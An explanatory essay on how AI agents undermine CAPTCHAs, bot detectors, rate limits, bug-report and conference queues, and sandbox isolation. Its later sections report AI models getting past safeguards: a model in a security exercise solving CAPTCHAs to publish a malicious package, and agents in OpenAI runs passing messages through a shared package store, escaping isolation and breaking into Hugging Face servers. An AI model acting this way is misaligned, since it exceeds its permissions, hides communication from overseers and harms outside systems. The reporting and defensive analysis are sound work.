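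CAPTCHAs originally relied on puzzles that computers could not solve. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how generative models broke the text puzzles and deep learning defeated the image puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile then replaced puzzles with scores based on how visitors behave. People still call these products CAPTCHAs, although they no longer depend on a problem that computers cannot solve.

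CAPTCHAs never kept out all automated visitors, because spammers could pay people to solve the puzzles. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, in that the task takes a person little effort but is expensive to automate. On that view, a CAPTCHA can still be useful after programs learn to solve it, as long as solving it costs more than the attacker stands to gain.

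### Puzzles, browser checks and behaviour scoring

The name now covers three kinds of test, which commercial products often combine.

| Kind of test | What it examines | What it assumes | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | The visitor's answer | Software cannot find the answer cheaply and in time | Models can read distorted text and recognise pictures |
| Browser check | The visitor's browser and device | Automated visitors use unusual or incomplete browsers | An agent can work in an ordinary browser, even the user's own |
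| Behaviour scoring | Mouse movements, timing and sometimes past activity | Software behaves differently from people | Developers can try to make an agent behave like a person |

Browser checks fail silently when an agent works in a person's own browser. A customer who uses Claude for Chrome has a real browser on a real computer, with months of cookies from ordinary browsing. The check correctly finds nothing unusual, so the site treats the agent as a person.

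Behaviour scoring has a better chance against agents. In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy argue that AI systems now match people's answers on many tasks but reach them by measurably different processes. They expect the difference to grow as models get larger. That may be right for agents whose developers don't care about being noticed, but it is less convincing for agents built to avoid detection, because their developers can measure the same differences and train them away. The three researchers publish through Roundtable, which sells a behaviour-based detector.

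### How well models solve the puzzles

In May 2025, people were still far better than AI agents at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle, leaving out distorted text and simple picture classification because basic models could already solve those. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, and even the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, fell well short of that. The most expensive model cost $94.60 to run and solved 5% of the puzzles.

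Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse, mainly because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out.

A 60% success rate is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because sites often let visitors try again. As with repeated hostile emails, the chance of at least one success rises quickly. Over three independent tries, it is about 78% for a solver that succeeds 40% of the time and about 94% for one that succeeds 60% of the time. *COGNITION* (2025), which uses 40% as its working threshold for an easy puzzle, gives similar estimates. Models reached that threshold on most puzzles that required only recognition, but did poorly on six harder types.

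The results from 2026 are also uneven:

- In March, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reported overall success rates of 56.8% for GPT-5.4 and 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model trained specially for CAPTCHAs reached 84.2%, up from 39.3% before the training.
- In June, *HLL* (2026) tested ten families of interactive puzzle on clean web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, but it still made mistakes when it had to select icons in order or rearrange a board. Copying out text was the easiest task for models overall.
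- A September paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, reported 85.4% across 16 types of puzzle for a system that improves with use. In a simulated year-long contest, the CAPTCHA's operator altered the images every month, and the solver recovered every time.

These studies used different puzzles, so their percentages don't form a trend. They do suggest that specialized training matters more than general ability. A site operator who sees a bot fail today can't assume it will still fail next month.

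Ordinary scripts could already break some deployed puzzles without AI. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Bern University of Applied Sciences study of a puzzle in which the visitor rotates part of a picture until it lines up. An ordinary script solved all ten examples, taking 0.006 seconds for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven, while GPT-4o and Grok each solved one. Random guessing would also solve about one in ten, since there were eight possible answers. The original assumption that software could not solve this puzzle had been false for years, but a site that tested only AI models against it could have concluded that it was fairly safe.

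### How often detectors catch agents

Studies of CAPTCHA solvers measure whether a model can find the answer. A website owner also needs to know whether the whole system, including any browser checks and behaviour scoring, detects that the visitor is an agent. Most published figures on detection come from companies that sell detectors.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared the company's own product, Proof of Human, with reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%.

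Roundtable was testing its own product against its rivals, so its ranking calls for caution. An overall detection rate can also hide a difference between simple scripts and AI agents. Browser checks should catch simple scripts more easily, because these often run without a normal browser, while agents usually have one. A site owner who tests a CAPTCHA with a simple script could therefore get a good result even if the CAPTCHA misses many agents.

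In November 2026, another vendor, Resemble AI, reported a much wider spread. It found that six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, while its own product, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). The company gave no sample size and did not say how often RAD-S1 mistakes a person for an agent.

The missing error rate matters because a detector that flags every visitor catches 100% of agents. Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors, of whom 1,000 are agents, and a detector catches 98.8% of the agents but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It would flag 988 agents and 4,950 people, so about five in six flagged visitors would be human. The 5% is invented, but without the real figure nobody outside the company can tell whether the product is usable.

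hCaptcha (2026) defends its puzzles on different grounds. It says they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, which reduces the total volume. This is another vendor's account of its own product, but it does not require the puzzles to be unsolvable. If each pass cost an attacker five cents, one account would still be trivial to open, while a million spam accounts would cost $50,000.

### A frontier model stuck on a CAPTCHA

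In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of a security exercise in which one of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5, had great trouble with CAPTCHAs. The exercise was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left a connection open. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It first had to register for an account, which required completing a CAPTCHA.

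Capelouto (2026) notes in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the transcript of the model's reasoning runs to 1,022 pages. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, quotes the data scientist Colin Fraser, who estimated that about 95% of it was spent on CAPTCHAs.

That is probably an exaggeration. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that gives page counts for the model's main struggles with CAPTCHAs. These add up to roughly a quarter of the transcript, though the article may not list every attempt. That is still a lot for a test that takes most people a few seconds. Anthropic's timeline covers 1,881 actions, more than 400 of which came after the model first published the package.

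According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model read a CAPTCHA's distorted letters correctly, then spent a long time trying to find the odd animal out, comparing nearly identical crocodiles and looking for a cat among gorillas. After it learned to pick the right pictures, PyPI kept rejecting it because it reasoned for more than two minutes, and its proof of having passed expired in the meantime. Dellinger also reports that the model spent half an hour solving CAPTCHAs for an email address it had already obtained.

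After hours of work, the model got past the CAPTCHA, then registered and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that deliberately scan new packages. That scanning, and PyPI's removal of the package within an hour, limited the harm.

### Why both findings can be true

The solver studies and the Mythos 5 transcript seem contradictory because they measure different things. A benchmark usually presents one puzzle on a clean page and counts correct answers. On a real site, the agent also has to notice that the puzzle has opened in a new window, click in the right place, finish before the time runs out and then complete the rest of the form. When the Bern researchers asked models just to click the one ring with a gap in it, the models often described the right ring but could not give coordinates accurate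 enough to click it.

Speed explains another part. Mythos 5 and GPT-5 both failed some tests because they reasoned for too long, so a model that reasons more carefully can do worse when the test is timed. The type of puzzle also matters, and Mythos 5 solved the distorted text, which *HLL* found easiest for models. Mythos 5 was also a general-purpose model, whereas the best results in the solver studies came from systems built for the task.

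An agent that usually fails a CAPTCHA can also get through by retrying. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it has about a 95% chance of passing at least once in 60 independent attempts. A site can make this harder by blocking visitors after repeated failures, but it will also block some people who are bad at puzzles. One pass was enough to let a malicious package into PyPI, but a forum worried about thousands of spam accounts can tolerate an occasional pass if each one takes an agent hours.

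It is less clear how much the newest models have improved. Anthropic repeated parts of the Mythos 5 scenario with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but it compared how often they took harmful actions, not how well they solved CAPTCHAs. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Some of Schneier's readers could not get past the early levels. The game isn't designed to keep attackers out, so it doesn't show how well Astra would do on a protected registration page. Still, the solver studies mostly tested models that have since been replaced, so site owners have reason to treat the reported success rates as out of date and probably too low.

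### Phones and hands as proof of a person

Google's answer, described in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025), is a challenge in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. The phone then provides an attestation, a signed statement about the device that a website can check. Zhen and Hamilton expect this to break the business model of large-scale attackers, because software cannot affordably fake a unique person using a unique piece of hardware.

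Requiring users to scan a code with a phone replaces an assumption about intelligence with one about cost, which should last longer because better models do not make phones cheaper. But the attestation proves more about the phone than about its owner. An attacker can buy many phones, and a person can scan the code and then hand the browser back to an agent. A successful scan shows that somebody with a phone was probably there at one moment, which may be enough to deter bulk registration but does not show who performs the next action.

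Some people don't have a phone that this verification accepts. In May 2026, Holwerda drew attention to a support page that lists a recent version of Google Play Services as a requirement for Android phones (*Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, 2026). People who remove Google's software from their phones to avoid tracking would fail for that reason alone. Doctorow objects that the scheme lets companies block users of independent versions of Android (*Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, 2026). These users are human, and many of them chose those versions to protect their privacy.

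Google is also testing a challenge that uses a webcam. McNeal (2026) explains in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that the visitor makes gestures such as a wave, and Google extracts data about the hand's position from the video. The visitor has to let a website's security supplier use the camera, perhaps just to open a forum account.

Visitors who have no webcam or cannot make the gesture get the older visual and audio challenges instead. An agent can presumably get them too, in which case the check is only as strong as the older challenges. But if Google removed them, it would exclude disabled people. Any CAPTCHA with an accessible version has this problem, and it gets worse as models improve at the tasks designers choose for accessibility, such as transcribing speech.

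Behaviour scoring avoids puzzles and cameras, but it intrudes on visitors' privacy in a way they are less likely to notice, because the site or its supplier has to record how they move the mouse and when they click. Pogorelec points out that the puzzles in the Bern study come from sites whose visitors switch off JavaScript, which this recording depends on, because they don't want to be tracked. Those sites can use only puzzles, including the one that a script solved in 0.006 seconds.

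In June 2026, TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* reported that Cloudflare was working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on an alternative protocol to manage bots without CAPTCHAs, which they plan to submit as a standard. Whether it avoids the problems of Google's scheme will depend largely on who is allowed to vouch for visitors and what happens to visitors nobody vouches for.

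### A test that admits agents

Some services are meant for agents, and their operators may want to keep people out. One example is Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote. Xu and colleagues designed a test for such services, aCAPTCHA, which uses tasks that an agent can finish faster than any person.

The test looks for three abilities: taking actions (*x*), reasoning about text (*r*) and remembering information from one step to the next (*s*). Each counts as 1 if the visitor demonstrates it within a time limit τ, and as 0 otherwise. The limit has to satisfy

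*T*(AI) ≪ τ ≪ *T*(human)

where *T* is the time needed to respond. An agent then scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A person has all three abilities but is too slow to show any of them, and scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩. A simple script can act and remember but cannot reason about new text, so it scores ⟨1, 0, 1⟩.

The last distinction is aCAPTCHA's main advance over earlier "reverse CAPTCHAs", which used tasks that a ten-line script can do, such as decoding a string or computing a checksum. In aCAPTCHA, the visitor has to understand a written scenario and use what it learns in one round to choose the right step in the next.

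Progress in AI should make this assumption safer, because models may get faster while people will not. But a model that reasons slowly, as Mythos 5 did when it deliberated for two minutes over its pictures, might exceed the time limit and fail a test of whether it is an agent. The evaluation was also preliminary. The researchers ran real agents on several models but simulated the human visitors, using a model of how quickly people read and decide.

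A larger weakness is that a person can have an agent take the test and then use the account by hand. Spammers did the opposite with the original CAPTCHA, paying people to solve it for their software. Both tests show whether a person or a program answered the challenge, but the site's operator has to assume that the same person or program will use the account afterwards.

### When the agent is a customer's own

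Most website owners have no reason to care whether a visitor is a person or an agent. An airline, for example, is happy to sell a seat to a customer who sends an agent to buy it. But if the booking page has a CAPTCHA, the agent may get stuck, and the customer has to solve the puzzle. If the agent solves it instead, the airline's records wrongly show a human visitor. The customer has done nothing dishonest, but the airline may treat the agent's later mistakes as the customer's own choices.

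Blocking agents most harms people who use them because they find websites hard to use. A customer who cannot hold a mouse steadily might ask an agent to fill in a form. A system that scores behaviour could then block the customer because the agent moves the mouse like a machine, even though the customer might not be able to complete the form without it.

hCaptcha thinks legitimate agents should identify themselves, and some agents can already sign their requests so that a site can recognise their operator. Self-identification works only if sites treat honest agents at least as well as disguised ones. If a shop blocks every agent that announces itself, developers have a reason to make their agents look human, and the disguised ones become harder to tell from an attacker's.

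Even perfect detection of agents would not help some sites tell customers from scalpers. Zhen and Hamilton imagine the launch of a popular product at which 10,000 customers each send an agent to buy one item. They compare this with a launch at which one scalper sends 10,000 agents to buy the whole stock for resale. A traditional security system would detect the same burst of automated traffic in both cases. Blocking all agents would turn away the 10,000 customers, but admitting them all could let the scalper buy everything. Before agents, a CAPTCHA could help the shop because passing it usually took a person's time, which limited how many purchases one person could make.

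## Rate limits and queues sized for human pace

A shop that can't tell customers from scalpers can still limit how fast anyone buys. A rate limit caps how many requests one account or network address can make in a given time, and the server refuses any more until enough time has passed. The limit applies equally to people and software, so software can't get past it by acting like a person. Its weakness is that the cap was usually chosen with people in mind.

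### How operators choose the number

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) illustrates the problem of capacity with a service that can handle 100 requests per second and receives 200. The server has to drop some, and without information about the senders it can only drop requests at random. A limit per client is fairer, because the server can refuse requests from the one address that sends ten times as many as the others. Many people may share an address, for example through a company network, so an operator that allows each person ten requests per second might allow a shared address 100.

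Rate limits also slow down scripts run from stolen accounts. An account that suddenly makes hundreds of requests a minute has probably been stolen.

Both uses depend on the unstated assumptions that one account is one person and that a person pauses to read between requests. Someone who clicks every two seconds for a minute makes 30 requests, so a limit of 60 a minute looks generous. Operators also rely on most customers staying far below the limit. A service that can handle 100 requests per second could serve only 100 accounts if each used its full 60 a minute, but it may safely have thousands of customers because hardly any of them come close.

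### Eight threads on one account

tianpan.co's *Your APIs Assumed One Human at a Time* describes a calendar service with a limit of 60 requests a minute per user, which its engineers had set for an interface on which nobody could click that fast. A customer then turned on an assistant that started eight parallel threads whenever the user asked it to find a time next week. The limit took effect within three seconds and spoiled half the assistant's responses. This is a second-hand anecdote from a personal blog, but the arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If each thread makes three calls a second, the account makes 8 × 3 = 24 calls a second and uses up its allowance in 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5 seconds.

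If the server counts requests by the minute and the assistant reaches the limit in 2.5 seconds, the server refuses all further requests for the other 57.5 seconds. By the time the refusals start, the assistant may have read the user's calendar for Monday and Tuesday but not the rest of the week. If its developers did not plan for refusals, it may treat the missing days as free and suggest a time when the user is busy.

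Letting all eight threads run for a full minute would require raising the limit to 24 × 60 = 1,440 requests per minute for each account. Five accounts could then overload the service, which handles 100 requests per second, when it used to take more than 100 accounts. A thief with a stolen password could copy 10,000 records in about seven minutes instead of nearly three hours. In both cases, the limiter's log would show every account within its allowance.

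A smaller increase doesn't solve the problem either, because agents send requests in bursts. tianpan.co describes a planner that sends 500 requests in ten seconds and then nothing for five minutes. That averages about 97 a minute, under a limit of 100, but a limiter set for a steady pace would refuse most of the burst.

The blog recommends two limits instead of one. The first caps how many of an account's requests the server works on at once. This protects capacity directly, because each unfinished request ties up a scarce resource, such as a database connection. The second caps the total over a longer period and can be generous. Costly actions such as sending email get their own quotas. These limits should keep the service running without breaking the assistant, but they don't restore script-like behavior as a warning sign of theft, because honest customers' accounts now behave that way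 too.

Human pace also hid some faults unrelated to capacity. A person who sees an error after pressing "book" will often check before pressing it again, and will complain about a double charge. An agent may retry without checking, create two bookings and report success. The usual fix is to attach a unique key to each request so the server can recognise a repeat, but many internal services treat the key as optional.

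### Crawlers and agents on public sites

Rate limits are harder to enforce on public sites, because most visitors have no account and the server can count requests only by IP address. A crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, can spread its requests over many addresses and stay under the limit on each. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute in which Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of evading blocks by changing addresses and impersonating other visitors.

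On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published an investigation of agents that it believes OpenAI operated. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the Foundation found that these agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search a free database of facts. That service had a partial outage in May, when half of external queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

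Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. The total number of queries isn't enough to determine whether it did. If the agents sent 300,000 queries evenly over a month, that would be about one every nine seconds, which a public database should handle easily. The same number in a single day would be three or four every second, and one complicated query can use far more of a server's resources than many simple ones.

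Even so, such traffic can go unexplained for months. The outage was in May, and the Foundation named a likely source in October, after it set out to learn whether agents known to have affected other organisations had also reached its sites. Wikimedia allows bots to edit its pages if their operators disclose them and the community's editors approve, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that nobody did so for these agents. A donor-funded service also pays for the extra servers and for the staff who trace the requests.

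### curl's queue of security reports

Some queues never had a limit because the effort of submitting to them kept the volume low. Anyone may report a security flaw to an open-source project, but finding and documenting one used to take days of skilled work, and few people did it.

Curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over networks, has the best public record of what happened next. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that in September 2025 the project's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and sent a first reply within an hour on average.

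curl had paid rewards for confirmed flaws since 2019, to persuade people to put in the effort. Once a chatbot could write a convincing report, the rewards attracted people who had made no effort at all. In slides from October 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, dissects a report about a function that did not exist, with invented output from a crash that never happened. The team still had to read such reports carefully enough to find that out.

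According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, Stenberg added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards, which daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

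The junk did stop, but the queue grew.

| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day, for several days |
| Third week of November 2026 | 8 in the week |

daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March. By April, the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. By October, every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI in some way, as Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, notes. He no longer calls them slop, because they are typically correct, if much too long.

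Ending the rewards may have helped reduce the junk reports, though better models probably helped as much. Neither reduced the work, because an accurate report takes longer to handle than a fake one. The team has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability or only a bug, find out when it entered the code, write a patch and publish an advisory. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full-time, on a team that had seven members a year earlier. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) he writes that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

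People often advise him to ignore reports written with AI. He replies that users would still have the flaws, and that some of the maintainers have contracts to provide secure releases. Attackers can also run the same tools. Following the advice would have meant ignoring a report of a serious flaw. As of May, the most recent curl flaw rated "high" dated from October 2023, but Anthropic reported another in the autumn.

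In October the project cut the number of proposed code changes that any contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg explained in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, one of his weekly emails. Since 26 October, it has also asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and only serious ones in private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high".

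Handling reports in public doesn't reduce the work on each one, but outsiders can share it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before a fix reaches all users. That added risk is probably smaller than it once was. The team now receives detailed duplicates from people who run similar tools, so a privately reported flaw may not be much of a secret.

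The early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Stenberg wrote on 14 November 2026 that more than 50 reports had come in by the public route. Another 45 findings had arrived in one file from a scanning programme that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, and the team had confirmed five of them as vulnerabilities. On 21 November he reported a calmer week with no confirmed vulnerabilities, and said that a record number of people, more than 200, had contributed code during the year. Many of the newcomers use AI and pick up the publicly listed problems. But weekly numbers fluctuate, and by his email of 5 December, Anthropic had sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after its next release.

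### STOC 2027 and caps per author

Academic conferences also relied on the effort of writing to limit submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. A paper could take its authors months, and people who knew the field's standards mostly didn't submit weak work.

The programme committee for STOC 2027 expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes this to AI tools, which can now help people make progress on important open problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limited each author to five papers, required real names and made the submissions public. STOC's public list still reached 1,665 papers, about twice as many as before.

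The cap may still have kept out some papers, since nobody knows how many would have arrived without it. But it limits submissions per author, not the total. 333 people submitting five papers each could produce the whole list without breaking the rule. The cap also affects only prolific authors, who may account for little of the growth.

ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, has a similar difficulty. For 2027 it limits each author to 20 papers, which fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. Each author may also submit only one paper that has no co-author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. Submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000, by the STOC committee's figures. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that the second rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer "gift authorships", adding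 their names to papers they did not work on, and that it may hold back junior researchers with several good papers.

STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare it, but one of them must appear and present. This restores some of the effort that writing used to require, and it tests whether authors understand their own papers, which is the committee's concern. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn, so the committee may have fewer than 1,665 papers to review. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

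Most of this burden falls on authors, including those who wrote every line themselves. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which would take almost 700 hours if all 1,665 ran for 25 minutes. They still have to judge the papers, and with 99 committee members, that is about 17 papers each even if every paper had only one reader. The conference also lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and earlier work, so it is speeding up review as well as slowing submissions.

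A per-person cap works only if the operator knows who each person is. Researchers who submit to STOC use their own names and have reputations, so inventing a second identity would be risky and do little for their careers. When curl banned a reporter, by contrast, the reporter lost only an account name.

### Much of this traffic is wanted

Blocking all requests that arrive faster than a person could make them would reduce the load, but it would also block many uses that operators and the public value. Tori Noble argued in June 2026, in Techdirt's *scraping* section, that automated access helps journalists and researchers investigate discrimination and find security flaws, helps archives preserve pages, and helps shoppers compare prices. Noble acknowledges that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, and that some sites cannot afford more servers.

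Sites often welcome customers' own assistants too, like the agent that buys an airline seat. Cloudflare writes of "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". It sells tools for managing both, so it benefits from the view that sites need something subtler than a block. But the calendar example supports that view, because the customer was only using a feature they had been offered.

The queues contain even more useful submissions. Reports that have made curl safer have also exhausted its maintainers. ICLR accepted papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors at about half the usual rate, but its organisers call many of them excellent. A repair therefore has to make it harder to submit in volume without shutting out the useful submissions, and somebody has to bear that burden.

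### Signed requests

The easiest fix is for large agent operators to identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, an operator adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website checks it against the operator's public key. The site then doesn't have to rely on a name that any program can copy or a list of addresses that may be out of date. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud service and Cloudflare itself sign requests from their platforms.

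A site could then set one limit for everything an operator sends, however many addresses it uses, and would know whom to contact when something goes wrong. The cost is small and falls mainly on companies that can afford it. But a signature identifies the platform, not the customer who sent the agent, and an operator that expects to be blocked has no reason to sign. Cloudflare listed OpenAI as a signer in April 2026, yet in October Wikimedia could only say it believed the agents were OpenAI's. Those agents' requests were probably unsigned. An operator may sign requests from its official products but not from its other software.

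### Anonymous credentials with a quota

Signing suits companies better than individual readers, who may not want every website to know who they are. Cloudflare describes a "trilemma" in which a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so anyone can visit without giving a name, and a blocked visitor can return under a new identity.

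Anonymous credentials are an attempt to get closer to all three. The existing version, Privacy Pass, works in three steps:

1. A visitor passes a check, such as solving a challenge, and an organisation called the issuer gives the visitor's browser a supply of tokens.
2. The browser hands one token to a website with a request.
3. The website verifies that a trusted issuer made the token, but cannot connect it to the visitor or to any other token.

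Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, but they work poorly for rate limiting. An issuer that has given a visitor 100 tokens cannot cancel the rest if the visitor starts to misbehave after using the first few. Each token also works only once, so a busy client has to keep requesting more.

Cloudflare is helping to develop two successors, Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials and Anonymous Credit Tokens. Both are meant to let a client visit the issuer once and then produce many separate proofs for a particular site, each showing, for example, that the client has not exceeded its limit, without revealing who it is. A user could use the quota by hand or give it to an assistant with eight threads, without the site needing to distinguish between them.

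This restores the rule of one allowance per person only if each person can get just one credential. An issuer that asks only for an email address lets a scraper collect thousands of credentials, while one that asks for an approved phone excludes people with older or unusual devices, as critics said of Google's phone-based challenge. Cloudflare concedes that a system built to prove one harmless fact could later demand others. It proposes stopping if people can no longer reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves.

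### Making each request cost something

A site can also require proof of work, in which the visitor's computer has to solve a calculation that is slow to do and quick to check. As with hCaptcha's puzzles, the added work matters only when someone makes many requests. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker with powerful graphics processors or a network of hijacked computers can do the calculations easily, while an honest visitor with an old phone waits the longest.

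Their alternative, the reasoning gate, requires agents to expend the one resource they all use, text generated by a language model. It presents word puzzles that require several steps of reasoning about general knowledge. In their tests, solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. An agent using a browser got through in two to five minutes, and one using an interface made for agents took 17 seconds.

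At that ratio, if an attacker spent $92,000 solving puzzles, the site would spend $10,000 producing them, which is a lot for a service that runs on donations. The puzzles are also much harder for people. Human participants took 11 minutes and only partly solved them. A site would therefore have to show them only to agents, but CAPTCHAs are increasingly unable to tell agents from people. The gates make more sense on a separate interface that only agents use, where whoever sends the most requests pays the most. Even there, a student with one small research agent pays the same price per request as a company scraping the whole site.

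Charging AI companies for access would be simpler, and the website operator would at least receive the money. Cloudflare expects some publishers to do this if their present controls stop working. It also expects others to put everything behind a login, in which case ordinary readers would lose free articles.

Charging for bug reports would be harder to justify. A refundable deposit might have discouraged the people who sent curl invented crashes in the hope of a reward. Now that the reports are mostly accurate, volunteers would have to put down money to give the project something it used to pay for, and some would publish the flaw elsewhere or keep it to themselves. Stenberg would rather get money from the companies that build curl into their products, through support contracts that pay for more developers. Some already have such contracts, but he wrote in May that he had "no illusions" that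 much would change.

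## Isolated test environments and shared services

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep the program inside it from affecting anything outside, whereas most of the controls described so far keep people or programs from getting into something or taking too much of it. Researchers use sandboxes to run code they don't trust, including code that an AI model has just written.

### What isolation means on shared machines

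A data centre runs many programs on the same physical machines. Isolation gives each program its own files, memory and network rules, as if it had a computer to itself. Containers do this with few extra computing resources, but all the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, so it shares less with other programs on the machine and uses more resources.

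Complete isolation would make many programs useless. An agent that has to draw a chart from a spreadsheet, for example, will probably need a package, a ready-made piece of software, and packages normally come from public repositories on the internet. Operators can avoid connecting every sandbox to the internet by running their own shared package store. The store fetches a package from the public repository the first time a program requests it, then keeps a copy for later requests. OpenAI explains in a technical report that its research environment used such a store to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable.

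The store has a connection to the internet and a memory that outlasts any one program, and the sandboxes are supposed to have neither. Isolation therefore rested on three implicit invariants:

- The shared store carries software and not messages.
- Separate runs cannot learn from one another.
- The program inside is not looking for a way out.

Ordinary programs satisfy all three without any enforcement. A program that needs a package requests it by name, installs it and ignores everything else in the store. If a file is missing, the program stops with an error. Nobody needed a rule against leaving notes in the store, because no program would have written or read one.

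OpenAI intended most of its agents to work separately, but its technical report does not include messages between runs among the risks that the network controls were meant to address. The risks it lists are uncontrolled outgoing traffic, forbidden destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message in the package store, asking other agents for a file it needed but could not reach. This required no flaw in the software, because the agents had permission to use the store. Other agents found the message and added their own.

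OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages and also saw several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. They decided the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went out of service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

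Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. One of them, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

By 8 July, agents were communicating again and had reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped. Agents also got into part of OpenAI's research network.

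Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its side and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, a day after an internal alert, and said so publicly on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) still called the test environment "highly isolated". One of the environment's isolation controls had blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet on 9 July, but other agents had been online since 8 July.

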